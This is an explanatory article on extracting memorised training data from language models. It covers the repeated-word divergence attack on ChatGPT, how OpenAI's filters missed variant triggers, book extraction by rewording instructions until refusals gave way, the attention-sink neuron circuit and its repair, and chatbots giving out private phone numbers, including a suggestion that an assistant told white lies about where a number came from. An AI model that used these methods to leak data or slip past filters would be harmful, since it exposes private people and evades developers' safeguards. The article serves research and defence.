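The corpus was not ChatGPT's actual training data, and the automatic check missed any copied passage that the corpus lacked. To see how much this mattered, Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 on the web, while the automatic check had found 70. Some of this difference may come from a looser standard, since the manual search accepted nearly exact copies, but most of it is probably due to web pages missing from the corpus.

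The number of copies found depended heavily on the size of the corpus. With a random 200 gigabytes of it, the team would have found slightly less than 20% of the copies they found with all nine terabytes. They estimated that doubling the corpus would reveal another 20%. A team with a smaller corpus might have seen only a few matches and treated the leak as a curiosity.

One way to detect memorised text without a corpus is to compare how predictable a passage is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. A random-looking address is hard to compress, so if it is very predictable to the model, it was probably in the training data. Nasr and colleagues report that this method, which earlier researchers had developed, separated copied from invented text with high precision. But someone would have to suspect memorisation before thinking to use it.

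### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Nasr and colleagues had spent only $200, so they next asked how much more a larger budget would extract. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They can catch 100 fish, mark them, release them and catch another 100. If 10 of these have marks, the lake holds about 1,000 fish. This method only works if every fish is equally easy to catch. Nasr and colleagues found that it badly undercounts memorised passages because models produce some passages far more often than others.

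Good–Turing estimation doesn't need that assumption. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new:

chance of something new ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of items seen exactly once. Suppose a tester has collected ten copied passages, counting repeats. One passage appeared four times, another three times, and three others once each. Then n₁ is 3 and N is 10, so the chance that the next copied passage will be new is about 30%. This is because if the tester set aside each of the ten observations in turn, exactly three of them would not appear among the other nine.

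In the ChatGPT data, over 93% of the memorised passages had appeared only once, so most further copies would have been new. To estimate a total, Nasr and colleagues used a refined version of the formula in a simulation that repeatedly drew the next passage according to the estimated chances and updated the counts. The simulation gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences.

Nasr and colleagues call this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate". They had tried the same method on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model from which they could extract as much as they liked. The method consistently underestimated the total when it had too little data, and it became accurate only after about 500 million extracted examples. They had less than a thousandth of that number from ChatGPT.

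They instead assumed that ChatGPT's output would follow a curve similar to GPT-Neo's as the number of queries grew. This gave a second estimate of hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, which is more than a hundred times the first. Because it depends on an assumption about a model whose size and training data OpenAI had not disclosed, it is best read as a sign that the attack was far from running out of new text.

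Good–Turing estimation uses observations that somebody has already recognised and counted to estimate what hasn't been seen yet, so it can't estimate unknown failures in general. The ChatGPT estimate covers only passages that this attack would produce and this corpus would match. Before 31 July, the team had odd output but no counted examples, so they could not have applied the formula.

### OpenAI's filters and their gaps

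The team sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and waited 90 days, the usual disclosure period for security flaws, before publishing it on 28 November. Around that time, OpenAI began to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times, Breitenbach and Wood report. Requests to repeat a word "forever" also began to produce a warning that they might violate ChatGPT's rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* notes that the terms of service did not explicitly prohibit such requests.

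The new filter closely matched the published attack and missed a slightly different one. In January 2024, Dropbox's engineers sent GPT-3.5 a prompt that repeated the two-token string "jq_THREADS" 2,048 times. The model responded with documentation for the program jq. A longer prompt with the two-token phrase "/goto maiden" made GPT-4 print part of the Book of Genesis.

This need not contradict the earlier finding that only single-token words work, because Nasr and colleagues asked the model to do the repeating, whereas Dropbox put the repetitions in the prompt. When Dropbox asked GPT-4 to repeat the two-token phrase "poem secret" forever, it wrote more than 10,700 tokens of only that phrase, which fits the earlier finding.

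Dropbox's evidence of memorisation is weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues. The four matching stretches of the jq documentation were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, so none reached the 50-token standard, and the prompt contained the program's name. The Genesis passage was close but not identical to a published translation. However, OpenAI confirmed that both were cases of training data extraction. Dropbox reported them on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI was also blocking repeated strings of several tokens. Each filter blocked the form of the trigger that somebody had just reported, and neither removed the memorised text from the model.

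### Extraction from later models

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues believed that the repeated-word attack worked only on ChatGPT among the commercial models they had tested. They later applied a divergence attack to Google's Gemini. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also describes a second method, which uses OpenAI's service for customers to fine-tune its models on their own examples. Fine-tuning can undo part of the conversational training, and the altered model then reproduces text from its original training, including pieces of *New York Times* articles. This shows what the model has memorised, but the text leaks from the altered model, not the one ordinary users talk to.

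Newer commercial models can reproduce much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers randomly changed the spelling, capitals and word order of the instruction until one version worked. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book.

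| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they aren't a fair ranking. They are also far from typical, as Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10% or less for most of the eleven copyrighted books tested. The researchers told the companies about the method in September, and in December it still worked on some of the systems.

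This failure differs from the one in 2023. Ahmed and colleagues chose a famous book, knew how it began and could compare the output with a copy. A developer can run the same test and filter out well-known copyrighted text, but can't do either for an email signature that nobody knows the model has memorised.

Later research also shows that a single test can easily understate what a model will leak. Many tests take only one output for each prompt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) points out that this can miss passages that appear only after repeated attempts with the same prompt. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) found that small changes to a prompt extract different passages, and that combining several attacks doubled the amount recovered.

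Translated prompts can also make models reveal private data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web text that came just before an email address, phone number or social media handle and translated it into four other languages. Small open models still supplied some of the private details, although the translations were probably not in their training data. Paraphrasing the English text sharply reduced the leaks, so the models seem to need a fairly faithful version of the original content. A developer who tests only in English would miss some leaks.

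Repeated attempts can still miss memorised text, because a model may be very unlikely to produce a passage even when it is far more likely to do so than if it had never seen it. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a probability of between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, could be enough to show that the model had memorised a 50-token passage. At 10⁻²¹, someone would need about a billion trillion attempts to see the passage once. The researchers therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. The 2023 definition requires only that a suitable prompt exists and does not specify how often it has to work.

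## Tracing the repeated-word failure to a circuit

OpenAI's filters blocked particular prompts, but nobody knew why repeating a word makes a model fail. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues guessed that a long run of one word might have the same effect as the special marker that separates documents joined end to end in pretraining data. Models learn to disregard whatever comes before this marker, so the repetition might make a model continue as it would at the start of a new document.

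They found some support for this in LLaMA-1, the first model in Meta's Llama series. As a word was repeated, certain activations in the last layer quickly came to resemble those for the start-of-text marker, which didn't happen with ordinary text. But the similarity didn't show which parts of the model were responsible.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the repeated-word failure to a circuit, a small set of components that together perform one computation. The researchers could reproduce the failure at will and, because they used open models, could read every activation while it happened.

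### Attention and attention sinks

Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. The attention part consists of many heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). It then uses the queries and keys to decide how much weight token i gives to token j:

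weight = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of each list, and the sum covers token i and every token before it. The head's output for token i is the average of the values, using these weights. A token never attends to later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself.

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head must put its attention somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models put this surplus attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, and named them attention sinks.

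Models depend on their sinks to write fluently. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a book while keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory. Perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, was 5,158 when the opening tokens had dropped out of memory and 5.40 when four of them stayed. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, at 5.60, so their position mattered, not their content.

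In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose that attention sinks form because they slow the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer mixes this information, and after many layers the tokens' activations can become too similar to be useful. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B, the change affected the other tokens much more without the start marker. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention went to the start marker.

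An attention sink also lets a head stay inactive. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is so small that the head adds almost nothing.

### How a model marks its first token

The first token can serve as a sink only if something distinguishes it from the others. Llama models use rotary position embeddings, which adjust queries and keys so that attention weights depend on how far apart two tokens are. These embeddings don't change the values, so the first layer receives no direct signal that a token comes first.

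Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 identifies the first token indirectly. In the heads of its first layer, a token's query matches its own key poorly, so the token attends mostly to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so its output contains only its own value, while the output for an ordinary later token is a mixture of values. This difference is so clear that a single neuron in the feed-forward part perfectly separated first tokens from later ones.

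One or two neurons in the second layer (the third in LLaMA-1), which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, then respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the token's activations. With these large activations, the token attracts high attention in later layers.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the enlarged activations in Llama 2 7B to the same place, the feed-forward part of the second layer. They also worked out how it produces such large numbers. For the few activations that grow, the output is approximately

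λ (s · h)²

where h is the token's activations, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Most tokens have almost no component in the direction s, so squaring it leaves next to nothing. The first token lines up with s and gets an enormous value. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary was enlarged in this way when placed first. The same tokens rarely were in other positions.

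### Why a long run resembles a first token

When a prompt contains only one repeated word, each token attends only to itself and identical copies. Their values are the same, so averaging them gives that same value, whatever the attention weights. Every token therefore gets the output that a first token would get. The sink neurons then enlarge all of the repeated tokens, and later layers give them all abnormally high attention.

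A real prompt also has a prefix, such as an instruction to repeat the word. Yona and colleagues prove a theorem for this case. Informally, if a fixed prefix comes before n copies of a token, the activations of the last copy approach those of the token alone as n grows.

The reason is that the prefix has a fixed length while every new copy takes some of the attention. If a prompt has ten prefix tokens and a head attends equally to everything, the prefix gets half the attention after 10 copies and only 1% after 990. A head may favour the prefix, but only up to a limit, because queries and keys cannot be arbitrarily large. If δ stands for that limit, k for the number of prefix tokens and r for the size of the largest value, the head's output differs from that of a lone token by at most

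2rk · exp(δ) / n

Everything here except n is fixed, so the difference shrinks towards zero.

Yona and colleagues extend this from one layer to many by induction. Their proof assumes that each later layer's output for the last token depends only on that token, but the output also depends on the early copies, which still carry traces of the prefix. The conclusion should still hold, because the early copies lose their share of the attention in the same way.

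The theorem doesn't determine how many copies a given model needs. In Llama 2, the first layer's output for a repeated word was already close to its output for the lone word within 500 copies. Turning the repeated tokens into sinks took the following numbers:

| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |
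| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

A tester who tried a few hundred repeats would have found nothing in any of these models.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, had found independent evidence for this account. They counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. With natural text, 92% of the heads in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B did so. With one token repeated and no prefix, none did in either model. The sink had spread across the repeated tokens, which all had the same enlarged activations and so shared the attention. Random tokens left most of the sinks in place, so the effect comes from the tokens being identical rather than meaningless.

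The theorem also fits a result that had puzzled Nasr and colleagues when they measured how likely gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was to continue repeating a word. For single-token words, the probability fell from 90% to below 0.1% soon after 250 repeats. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99% after several thousand repeats. When a run alternates between different tokens, each token can still attend to a different one, so its output remains a mixture. This simple explanation doesn't account for how Dropbox's engineers made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge using two-token strings.

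### Switching off the neurons

The evidence so far shows that repeated tokens and first tokens look alike inside the model. To test whether the sink neurons cause this, Yona and colleagues used ablation, which means switching off a component and observing what changes. They ranked neurons by how much each added to the start marker's activations, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero.

The test input for Llama 2 contained 1,200 repeats of the tokens in "Another one bites the dust". Turning off the sink neurons made activations much smaller for both the start marker and the repeated tokens. The same happened in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral. This is good evidence that the neurons that create the normal sink also enlarge the activations of repeated tokens.

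However, the ablation measured the size of activations and not what the models wrote, and only the output can show whether an intervention stops the divergence. The argument also depends on large activations attracting attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) supports this step, finding that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the first token's activations grow. But the link may not hold in newer designs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that adding a gate to the attention mechanism halved the largest activations while attention to the first token stayed about the same.

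### The repair and its cost

Setting the neurons permanently to zero would also remove the sink at the first token, which the model needs. Yona and colleagues therefore designed a repair that leaves the first token alone. It records the sink neuron's value at the prompt's second token, which is normally not a sink, and copies that value to every later token in the prompt and every token the model writes. The neuron then can't enlarge a repeated word's representation, however often the word repeats. For Llama 2, their code changes the value of one neuron, and the model needs no retraining.

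To find out what else the repair affects, they ran three models on five standard benchmarks with and without it. The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
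| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the two Llama models, whose scores moved in both directions. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.68 points on average, which looks like a small but real decline. This may be because the repair also suppresses something useful. Sun and colleagues found that much the same process that enlarges the first token can also enlarge full stops and line breaks in ordinary text.

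Yona and colleagues measure the repair's side effects better than its benefit. They show a few examples in which a repaired model no longer diverges, but they don't report how often the original and repaired models fail on a large set of prompts. The benchmarks consist of short questions, so they would not reveal harm to performance on long texts.

### Blocking repetition or changing the neuron

A rule that rejects repeated words doesn't require anyone to understand the model, and a company can deploy it almost immediately. OpenAI extended its filter within days of Dropbox's report, whereas the circuit analysis appeared more than a year after the original attack.

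But the failure depends on what happens in the first layers, which a rule about the prompt's wording doesn't check. Yona and colleagues used their analysis of the first layer to construct inputs that contain no repetition but produce the same enlarged activations through the same neurons. A rule against repeated words would let these inputs through. The repair, by contrast, holds the neuron's value fixed whatever the prompt contains.

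The researchers did not measure how often their non-repeating inputs make a model diverge or leak training data, so they show a gap in the rule but not how useful it would be to an attacker. Still, nobody would have thought to test these inputs from studying the 2023 prompts, because the two have nothing visible in common. Knowing the cause made it possible to find further triggers, which is a strong argument for looking for causes even when a filter has already stopped the known attack.

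A developer could monitor the sink neurons instead of changing them. A high value far from the start of a text would be a warning sign even if nobody had anticipated the prompt. These neurons also have high values at some full stops and line breaks in normal text, which would cause false alarms, so the monitor would probably have to look for high values at many tokens at once.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks that form in the middle layers, well after the neurons that Yona and colleagues identified. Neither the repair nor a monitor on those neurons covers these later sinks. It is not known whether these sinks can make a model diverge.

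### Models that keep their sink

Some models largely keep their sink when a token repeats. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the share of heads with a sink in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, fell only from 77% to 62%. GPT-2 models add a list of numbers to each token that depends on its position, so the first copy of a word differs from the second before the first layer.

In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with the input "the the the" and found another exception in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Each of its attention heads has a learned number in the denominator of the formula for attention weights, which absorbs surplus attention as an extra token would. This sink doesn't depend on recognising the first token, so repetition can't disperse it. Fu and colleagues studied attention patterns and didn't test whether GPT-OSS can repeat a word indefinitely.

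Developers can also train a model that never enlarges its first token so strongly. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models from scratch with different designs. Adding a step that rescales each block's output reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Sinks remained about as common, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. A good model therefore doesn't need the enlarged activations, which are a by-product of a common design. Because the sinks remained, finding out whether such a model still diverges would take a separate test.

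### Open questions about the circuit

Yona and colleagues studied four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found the exact first-layer behaviour described above only in Llama 2. In the other three, they identified the neurons that enlarge the tokens, but how the first token gets its mark is less clear. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same analysis on the version of ChatGPT that leaked personal details. Its similar symptoms make a similar cause plausible, but there is no direct evidence of one.

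In Llama 2, long runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" did not create sinks. The theorem allows for this, because it guarantees convergence only as the run grows without bound, and Llama 2 can read only about 4,000 tokens at once. Slow convergence is probably a better explanation than these words being unusual as first tokens, since Sun and colleagues found that 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary are enlarged when they come first. But nobody has explained why some words would converge more slowly than others.

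The largest gap in this explanation is how divergence leads to the release of memorised text. If the last copy of "poem" has nearly the same activations as the word alone, it makes sense that the model stops following the instruction and continues as it would after text beginning with "poem". This may also be why that word tended to produce entire poems from ChatGPT. But the similarity in activations doesn't explain why the model would exactly copy a training document instead of writing a new poem. In the 2023 tests, LLaMA-1 also diverged after many repeats, but it did not print training data.

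Yona and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and their example of a leak is weak. When they prompted the open model Pythia 12B with "as" repeated 50 times, it wrote a passage about 3D printing that paraphrases a web page in its training data. The passage would not count as memorised under the 50-token standard.

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that distinguishes leaks from other kinds of divergence. They gave Llama 2 70B 500 prompts asking it to repeat a token, and it stopped repeating in 78% of cases. Some of the resulting text was meaningless and some was memorised. They measured the model's uncertainty at each step as the entropy of its predictions:

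H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. H is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Before memorised text, entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. Other outputs sometimes had a rise too, but it was usually smaller or shorter.

Ko and colleagues then showed that inputs chosen to keep a model uncertain can extract memorised text without a request to repeat a word. They do not claim that uncertainty is sufficient for a leak, and they did not examine whether it comes from the sink circuit. A model is also uncertain at the beginning of a document, when almost anything could follow, so their result is compatible with the 2023 guess without confirming it. The result also means that a developer who repairs the sink neurons can't assume the memorised text is safe.

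## Ordinary questions that return private phone numbers

The repeated-word attack required a strange request, but chatbots have also given private phone numbers to people who only wanted to contact a business. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Google's Gemini had presented a software developer's private number as the customer service line of a payment company. The only source the developer could find for it was an old post on Quora, a question-and-answer site. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, adds that the developer lives in Israel and began getting customer service calls.

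A similar case occurred in Britain a year earlier. Belanger (2025) reports in *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man’s number is a company* that a record shop worker asked WhatsApp's AI assistant how to contact the train company TransPennine Express, and it gave him a private individual's number. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes this as a violation of privacy rights.

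*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish engineer, Fernando, who between August and October 2026 received at least eight messages and calls meant for businesses. An angry customer wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, and other people asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. When Fernando could find out where people had got his number, the source was mostly Gemini Flash, but a man looking for work as a cook had got it from ChatGPT. The people contacting him lost some privacy too, including a woman who sent him a question about a gynaecological treatment with her name and photo attached.

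Google told the newspaper *El País* that Fernando's case might be a hallucination, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). *‘AI gave me your number’* (Cuthbertson, 2026) describes an earlier complaint, to which Google responded differently. For more than a month, strangers looking for a lawyer, a locksmith or a product designer had called a person whose number Google's AI had given them. Google said it had safeguards to keep personal content out of its AI search features, and removed such content when it could verify that it had appeared. The person had sent Google a removal request but received no reply.

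That condition is hard for a victim to meet. The victim didn't ask the question, usually doesn't know how the caller worded it, and may get a different answer when trying it. Fernando learned what had happened only because the pharmacy customer sent him a screenshot.

The trigger in all these cases was a request for a business's contact details. Millions of people make such requests, and nobody has worked out which requests return a private number. The developer's logs would show a polite answer containing a phone number, and the user has no reason to doubt it before calling. The first person to notice the failure is therefore the owner of the number. Nobody knows how many other users saw Fernando's number and didn't call, so the eight contacts he received are only a lower limit on how often it was shown.

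### Where a wrong number can come from

A chatbot could produce a private number in at least four ways, and each would need a different repair.

| Origin of the number | Check that would reveal it | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised it | Search the training data for the number, and see whether the model still gives it with web search switched off | The training data |
| The chatbot found it in a live web search | Look at the pages the chatbot retrieved for that answer | The log of that conversation |
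| The model invented it, and it happens to be real | Rule out the first two origins, then request many numbers and count how often this one recurs | The training data, the log and many sampled answers |
| Fraudsters planted it online | Find pages that link the number to the company, and find out who controls the number | The pages and the phone company's records |

The origins can overlap. A model may memorise a real number but attach it to the wrong business, which is partly memorisation and partly invention. A planted number can reach users through the training data or a web search.

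ChatGPT appears to have used web search in Novak's own experiment. When he asked for his phone number, it gave one he had used for many years but no longer has. The number apparently came from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he sent to a US agency in 2016. When he asked for another number, ChatGPT gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak in Los Angeles. A number retrieved from a real page can still belong to the wrong person.

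Fernando's case is harder to explain. He has had his number since 2021 and suspects it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher whom *El País* consulted, thinks the number may have appeared on business pages that ended up in the data the chatbots use. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies AI at Cambridge and Valencia, suggested that the models may have invented it. Language models don't generate all digits equally often, so they may produce some combinations repeatedly.

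We can rule out that the AI produced Fernando's number by picking digits evenly at random. A Spanish number has nine digits, so even if the first is fixed, a random guess would match his about once in 100 million tries. Several strangers would almost never receive the same number in three months. This doesn't rule out Hernández-Orallo's explanation, which assumes uneven digits, but the unevenness would have to be extreme.

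Two companies' chatbots gave the same number, which slightly favours Petrini's explanation, because both could have learned it from the same web pages. But only one of the known cases involved ChatGPT, and models trained on similar text might also tend to produce the same digits. An ordinary web search for the number returned nothing, so the chatbots are less likely to have found it through a live search. That result is only weak evidence against memorisation, since a page can be taken down after a company has copied it into its training data.

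Planted numbers are easier to recognise because the fraudster wants to receive the calls. Cuthbertson reports that the security company Aurascape found fraudsters putting fake numbers in places such as Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, next to phrases like "official British Airways reservations number". The phone company Virgin Media O2 found that AI tools had given millions of people in Britain fake customer service numbers. Planting doesn't explain Fernando's case, because nobody profits from sending pharmacy customers to an engineer who tells them they have the wrong number.

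An outsider can switch off web search in some products and repeat the question. If the number still appears, it didn't come from a live search, but it could be memorised or invented. Telling which requires the training data, which neither Google nor OpenAI publishes for these models. The log of the original answer would show whether the chatbot used a search, but only the company has it. Asking the chatbot where it got the number is a poor substitute. In the WhatsApp case, Belanger suggests that the assistant may have been trained to tell white lies when users asked about the numbers it gave out.

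### Whose number it is and who is asking

A program can easily find phone numbers in a text. *A Benchmark for Semantic Sensitive Information in LLMs’ Outputs* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of detail structured because it follows a fixed format that a search pattern can match. But the pattern matches a pharmacy's number and an engineer's equally well. Whether a number is private depends on whose it is, whether that person wants it known, and who is asking.

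These facts can change while the number stays the same. Fernando's number might have been a valid business number before 2021. Novak points out that American cities used to deliver a book of nearly everyone's phone number to every home, and people didn't mind. He now keeps his personal number secret but freely gives out another one as a journalist. When he typed the public number into Gemini, it correctly named him as the owner, while four other chatbots would not. That answer was harmless, though it would have done harm if he had typed in his personal number.

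Developers can catch some requests for private details by looking at the question. A request for a named person's home address is an obvious privacy problem, and a model can refuse it. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak his own number, even when he invented an emergency for Grok and told Claude that he had forgotten it. Only Grok pointed out that he was asking about himself. The chatbots could not easily have verified that he was Novak, so they had to refuse him as they would anyone else.

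Refusals of this kind are unreliable. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, cites a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. The prompts were as simple as a name followed by the word "address". Still, a developer can repeat that test because both the request and the harm are known.

In the wrong-number cases, the question contains no such warning. A person who wants a pharmacy's number is asking for public information, and the answer looks like what they asked for. A filter would have to detect that the number belongs to somebody else. It could check whether the number appears on the pharmacy's own website before showing it, which requires no judgement about privacy. This would have caught Fernando's number. The check would be less useful for small businesses that have no website, and a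 fraudster could defeat it with a convincing fake site.

A company can also block a particular number after its owner complains. This protects the owner if the filter recognises every way of writing the number, but it doesn't protect people whose numbers haven't been reported.

Private facts written as ordinary sentences are even harder to detect, because no search pattern matches them. Zhang and colleagues asked 25 models simple questions based on news stories, of the form "Why did somebody do something?", and found sensitive statements in answers from every kind of model. They counted as sensitive any statements about a person's religion or politics, claims that could damage someone's reputation, and dangerous false information. Human labellers all agreed on whether an answer contained such material in 89% of cases, but agreement on how serious it was fell to 74%.

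Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a person's religion can be sensitive in one country and not in another. Circumstances also matter in one of their own examples, a statement that Taylor Swift has been vocal in supporting Democratic candidates. They class it as sensitive, although "vocal" means that she made her support public herself. A private citizen could lose a job if the same sentence were written about them.

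### Filters that block copied text

A developer could stop the model from copying its training data, which would avoid having to judge what is private. A filter would check each output against an index of the training text as the model writes. If the latest output matched a stretch of training text of a certain length, the filter would block it or make the model choose a different next token.

A filter that blocks only exact matches misses near-copies. For example, if it blocks exact matches of 50 tokens and the model copies a 99-token passage but changes the middle token, the filter lets the passage through because the two matching runs are only 49 tokens each.

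Shortening the required match catches more near-copies but also blocks ordinary writing. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and found 826 of them word for word. A filter that blocked every copied sentence would therefore block many common ones.

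Phone numbers are shorter than any practical threshold. A nine-digit number is about nine tokens long even if each digit counts separately, and adding a country code or moving the spaces breaks an exact match. A filter that ignored spaces and matched only the digits would also block every business number in the training data. In the wrong-number cases, the harmful part may not be copied. Even if the model memorised Fernando's number, the statement that it belongs to a pharmacy could be new.

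### Measuring leaks with and without an attack

Most research on memorisation measures what a model can be made to reveal. The phone number cases raise the question of how much training text a model reveals when nobody is trying to extract it. Barmina and colleagues built a test called PROPME that measures both "capability", which is what the model reproduces under attack, and "propensity", which is what it reproduces without one.

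They needed models whose entire training data is public, so that they could look up every output instead of guessing where it came from. They chose three:

- Comma, with 7 billion weights, trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text.
- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text from a collection called Dynaword and one-third Common Pile.
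- OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights, trained on about 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text called Dolma 3.

They tested DFM Decoder against both of its collections, which gives four pairs of a model and a corpus. All three are base models.

For each pair, the researchers compared five kinds of prompt. The attack gave the model the first 50 tokens of a training document. The other four gave it no training passage to continue. They were the marker that starts a document alone, that marker plus one common word such as "The", an everyday sentence, and a sentence from an unseen source similar to the training data. The researchers discarded any sentence that appeared in full in the training data, because it would have turned the test into an attack.

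Each setting produced 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens, for a total of 200,000. The program SimpleTrace then compared every output with the full training corpus, using suffix arrays like those in the ChatGPT study. For each token in an output, it finds the longest stretch that starts there and also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, up to 13 for an output of 256 tokens, and retrieves up to ten training documents that contain each one. Finally, it joins overlapping stretches if the joined text also occurs in the corpus. In a trial with 360 passages from known documents, it found the exact text every time and the original document 357 times. In the other three cases, the passage occurred in more than ten documents.

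Outsiders can't run this check on Gemini or ChatGPT. Even with public data, it requires a lot of computing and storage, because indexing Dolma 3 took at least 60,000 hours of processor time and produced a 52-terabyte index.

To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score:

propensity score = p / (p + c)

p is the amount of copying without an attack and c is the amount under attack. If 1% of outputs contain copied text without an attack and 9% do under attack, the score is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A score of 0.5 means the model copies the same amount in both settings, and a higher score means it copies less under attack.

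The score doesn't measure how common copying is, since rates of one in a million and nine in a million also give 0.1. Barmina and colleagues therefore report p and c with every score, and they warn that a low score doesn't show that a particular document is safe.

### Copying from sentences and empty prompts

The table shows how often an output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. Each range covers the four pairs.

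| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Start of a training document (the attack) | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Natural sentences led to far less copying than the attack. Barmina and colleagues also measured near-verbatim recall, which is how much of a training text an output reproduces, allowing small differences. It was 4 to 57 times higher under attack than with natural sentences. The propensity scores for natural sentences were between 0.02 and 0.20.

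This is somewhat less reassuring when each prompt is tried repeatedly. Across ten outputs per prompt, between 3.3% and 7.2% of everyday sentences produced a long copied passage at least once.

With empty prompts, by contrast, near-verbatim recall was at least as high as under attack in three of the four pairs. For Comma, it was 0.035 with an empty prompt and 0.029 under attack, so the score is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.029), or about 0.55. Only OLMo 3's excess was large enough to rule out chance. With an empty prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a long copied passage, compared with about 9% under attack.

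The exception was DFM Decoder tested against Common Pile, because without a prompt this model mostly writes Danish and had little opportunity to copy English text. When given one English word as a cue, it copied about as much as it did under attack.

Nasr and colleagues guessed that a repeated word puts a model in the same state as the marker between documents. The high rates for empty prompts fit this guess, since Comma and OLMo 3 received only such a marker and copied a great deal. But this support is indirect, because Barmina and colleagues didn't test repeated words.

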